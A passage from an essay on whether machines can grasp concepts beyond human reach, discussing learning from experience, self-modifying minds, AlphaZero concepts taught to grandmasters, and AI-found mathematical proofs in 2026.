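A mind's conceptual repertoire includes every concept it could form with its present make-up, so a mind can acquire a new concept without enlarging its repertoire. A student who learns what a prime number is, for example, gains a concept that was already in her repertoire. The second premise is plainly false if it means that minds cannot learn new concepts, but it is harder to refute if it means that they cannot form concepts outside their repertoire.

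Instruments mostly help with the first kind of growth. People's brains had always been capable of forming the concept of a microbe, and microscopes gave them the evidence they needed to form it. Notation can take people beyond the ideas they already have. Once mathematicians described a point on a page by two numbers and a point in a room by three, they could write down a fourth number and work out what followed. This lets people calculate with a four-dimensional cube even though they cannot picture one.

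New senses change a mind's make-up, at least slightly. A living leaf and a piece of green plastic can look identical to people, but the leaf usually reflects much more near-infrared light. People can see this difference only if a camera translates it into visible colours. A machine can take infrared measurements directly as input, along with readings from any other sensors its builders attach.

Minds can also join together. Wolpert points out that when single cells evolved into many-celled animals, the animals could do kinds of computation that no single cell could, and he expects more jumps like this.

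### Learning from trials instead of people

Machines can also learn through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that machines have to learn mainly in this way to go far beyond human knowledge. They use "experience" to mean the data a machine gets from its own actions, so a machine with no inner life could have plenty of it.

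Silver and Sutton think imitating people probably cannot make a machine superhuman at many important tasks, partly because good human data is running out and does not include undiscovered theorems. Another reason is that developers often train models on the judgements of human experts, who rate a plan without seeing how it turns out. A machine trained this way cannot discover good strategies that the raters undervalue. Silver and Sutton suggest using "grounded" rewards, which come from results. For example, an expert can judge a cake recipe by reading it, but a grounded reward would come from someone who had eaten the cake.

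Silver and Sutton also worry that machines will inherit human mistakes. If people had trained a machine on human thought 5,000 years ago, it might have explained physical events as the actions of spirits. One trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by testing their ideas against the world, and Silver and Sutton say that a machine unable to do this would become an "echo chamber" of existing knowledge.

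Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker, so people wrote only about one in a thousand of the proofs.

Silver and Sutton call the limit set by human raters an "impenetrable ceiling", but it is a relative limit, since a machine trained on results could exceed it. People can often recognise good work they could not have produced, such as a funny joke, so the limit may also lie well above human performance.

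Human data alone can also take a machine past the people who supplied it. Suppose three doctors each diagnose 80 percent of patients correctly and make their mistakes independently. A machine that learned to predict each doctor's answer and went with the majority would be right at least

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

of the time, or about 90 percent. It would beat every one of its teachers without having any concept that they lacked. Silver and Sutton's argument is therefore stronger when it concerns new ideas than when it concerns accuracy.

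Even new ideas do not always require new data. Astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for more than fifty years when Einstein explained it. But a machine does need some way to tell good ideas from bad ones. In mathematics, a proof checker does this almost immediately, but an experiment in biology can take months.

### Whether a mind could redesign itself without limit

A machine that rewrites its own program changes its make-up, so it can enlarge its repertoire of concepts in the full sense. It is less clear whether it could eventually reach every concept or would remain limited by its starting point.

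In principle, the starting point hardly matters, because a computer that listed all possible programs, shortest first, would eventually write out the program of every mind that a computer could run. But about 10³⁰¹ programs are exactly 1,000 bits long, and a useful mind would surely need a much longer program. The computer would also have to recognise a better mind when it found one.

In practice, a self-modifying mind would probably make small changes and keep those that improved its scores on a set of tests. If it wrote the tests itself, they would reflect what it already understood. It might discard a change that would have let it form an important new concept, because none of its tests required that concept. It could therefore remain limited to the concepts it already had, even if it were free to change every part of itself.

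The history of life shows that simple beginnings need not limit what develops later. Our single-celled ancestors had no concepts, and a few billion years of small changes led from them to people who understand quantum physics. Their surroundings set the tests they had to pass. Similarly, a machine that tested its ideas against the world would be more likely to outgrow its original concepts than one that relied on its own judgment of them.

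Some concepts may still be impossible for a mind to grasp. Evolution may have missed whole families of minds because no series of small, useful changes leads to them, and a self-modifying machine could miss some for the same reason. If there are truths that no program could represent, a computer could never grasp them by rewriting its own program.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero is a good test of whether machines can go beyond human concepts, because it learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) still found that many human chess concepts could be decoded from the network's activity.

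In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and counted the independent patterns of activity that each set produced. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 patterns and the grandmasters' 7,857. The count is only a rough guide to the number of concepts, but it suggested that AlphaZero's games contained something the grandmasters' games lacked.

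To find particular concepts, the researchers compared the line of play AlphaZero chose in a position with a worse line that it had considered. If $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are lists of numbers describing the network's activity $t$ moves into the better and worse lines, they looked for a list of weights $v$, mostly zeros, such that

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every } t.$$

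The weights pick out a feature, such as control of more of the board, that is at least as strong throughout the better plan as in the worse one.

Schut and colleagues then kept a concept only if they could teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero that mostly chose different moves in the relevant positions. This removed 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts. They also dropped 27.1 percent of the remainder because patterns from human games could account for them too well, which left fewer than 2 percent of the original candidates.

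Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of these concepts without being told what they were. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

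Together they solved 25 percent of the puzzles before studying AlphaZero's moves and 47 percent afterwards. Their scores improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn to drive it away, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. This seemingly pointless detour mattered because the pawn's move weakened the defence of Black's king. Several moves later, AlphaZero could give up its queen for a bishop and a knight, which are usually worth much less, and still have the better position. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would have lost the game.

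The study had only four players, so it is a proof of concept, as Schut and colleagues say. They also accept that AlphaZero's solutions may have encouraged the players to look for strange moves in general. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero moves would have helped rule this out.

In an earlier version of *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) wrote that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". Their experiment supports this only for the concepts they tested, which they chose partly because another program could learn them. AlphaZero may have other concepts that no grandmaster could learn.

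The novelty of these concepts is also debatable. Chess players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but AlphaZero combined such ideas in ways that surprised the grandmasters. The researchers count any compact piece of useful knowledge as a concept, so a new combination of old ideas qualifies. McGinn meant something more demanding when he wrote about concepts that a mind could never form.

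### Proofs that people had missed

The machines that solved famous mathematical problems in 2026 fit the third premise more closely, because they did learn from human writing. In mid-2025, AI systems made headlines by winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. By December 2026, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 major open problems and released 372 results in a single day in October. Only 78 of those results were counterexamples, single cases that disprove a general claim.

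In October 2026, OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns puzzles about colouring dots joined by lines. Each line has a rule that pairs every colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find one by choosing a colour for one dot and following the lines, trying another colour if that fails. But according to the conjecture, when the best colouring obeys only 99 percent of the rules and there are enough colours, even finding one that obeys 1 percent is NP-hard. It follows that for many other problems, no fast method can do better than the standard approximations unless P and NP are the same.

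The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. In messages that her husband, Scott Aaronson, published in *The Mathocalypse*, she wrote that OpenAI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". In this field, a code is a way of writing something down with so much repetition that a few random checks will reveal errors. The well-known "long code", for example, records which of ten colours a dot has by answering every possible yes-or-no question about the colour, 1,024 in all. Moshkovitz called the new code "some alien craziness", different from both the long code and the "short code".

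Her reaction suggests that the machine found an idea outside the usual human approaches, but one that people can still conceive. She could tell that it was a code with a recursive construction, and she still thought there might be a proof using a more natural code. Some of her difficulty came from bad writing. She complained of irrelevant citations and unexplained references to earlier work, and had to ask an AI model to piece together the main claims from different parts of the paper.

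Other results clearly reused human ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick, replacing one kind of geometrical object with another from a distant field. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could not be further apart. Any mathematician could have tried the trick on those problems, but a machine can try far more combinations than a person.

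People can know that a proof is correct without understanding it. Leech and colleagues report that 42 percent of OpenAI's 372 results came with a complete computer-checked proof in Lean. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three of the other proofs or early versions and repaired 14. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that people seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs so far.

The gap between checking and understanding was even wider in November, when Anthropic's models proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean code (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). A person reading one line a second for 2,000 hours a year would need almost two and a half years to finish it. But Lean code spells out every tiny step, so a long proof may still contain only a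 few main ideas that people could learn.

Understanding matters because people can know from a checked proof that a theorem is true without knowing what else they could do with its ideas. Aaronson expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas behind all 372 results could use them for many new things, some practical. He adds that people could instead leave both the understanding and the applications to AI.

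These cases refute the claim that a machine trained on human writing can only repeat what people have already thought of, but they do not settle how the machines went further. The machines may have searched more widely among combinations of human concepts, as Sauer's trick suggests, or formed new concepts, as Moshkovitz's remark suggests. People had already posed these problems, so the results do not show that machines can pose problems that people cannot.

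If mathematicians come to understand the new code, then it was within human reach all along, as Deutsch would expect. Better evidence of a concept beyond people would be a computer-checked proof that mathematicians still could not follow after decades of study, even with patient explanations from the machine that found it. The proofs of 2026 are only weeks or months old, so nobody can yet say whether any of them fits that description.
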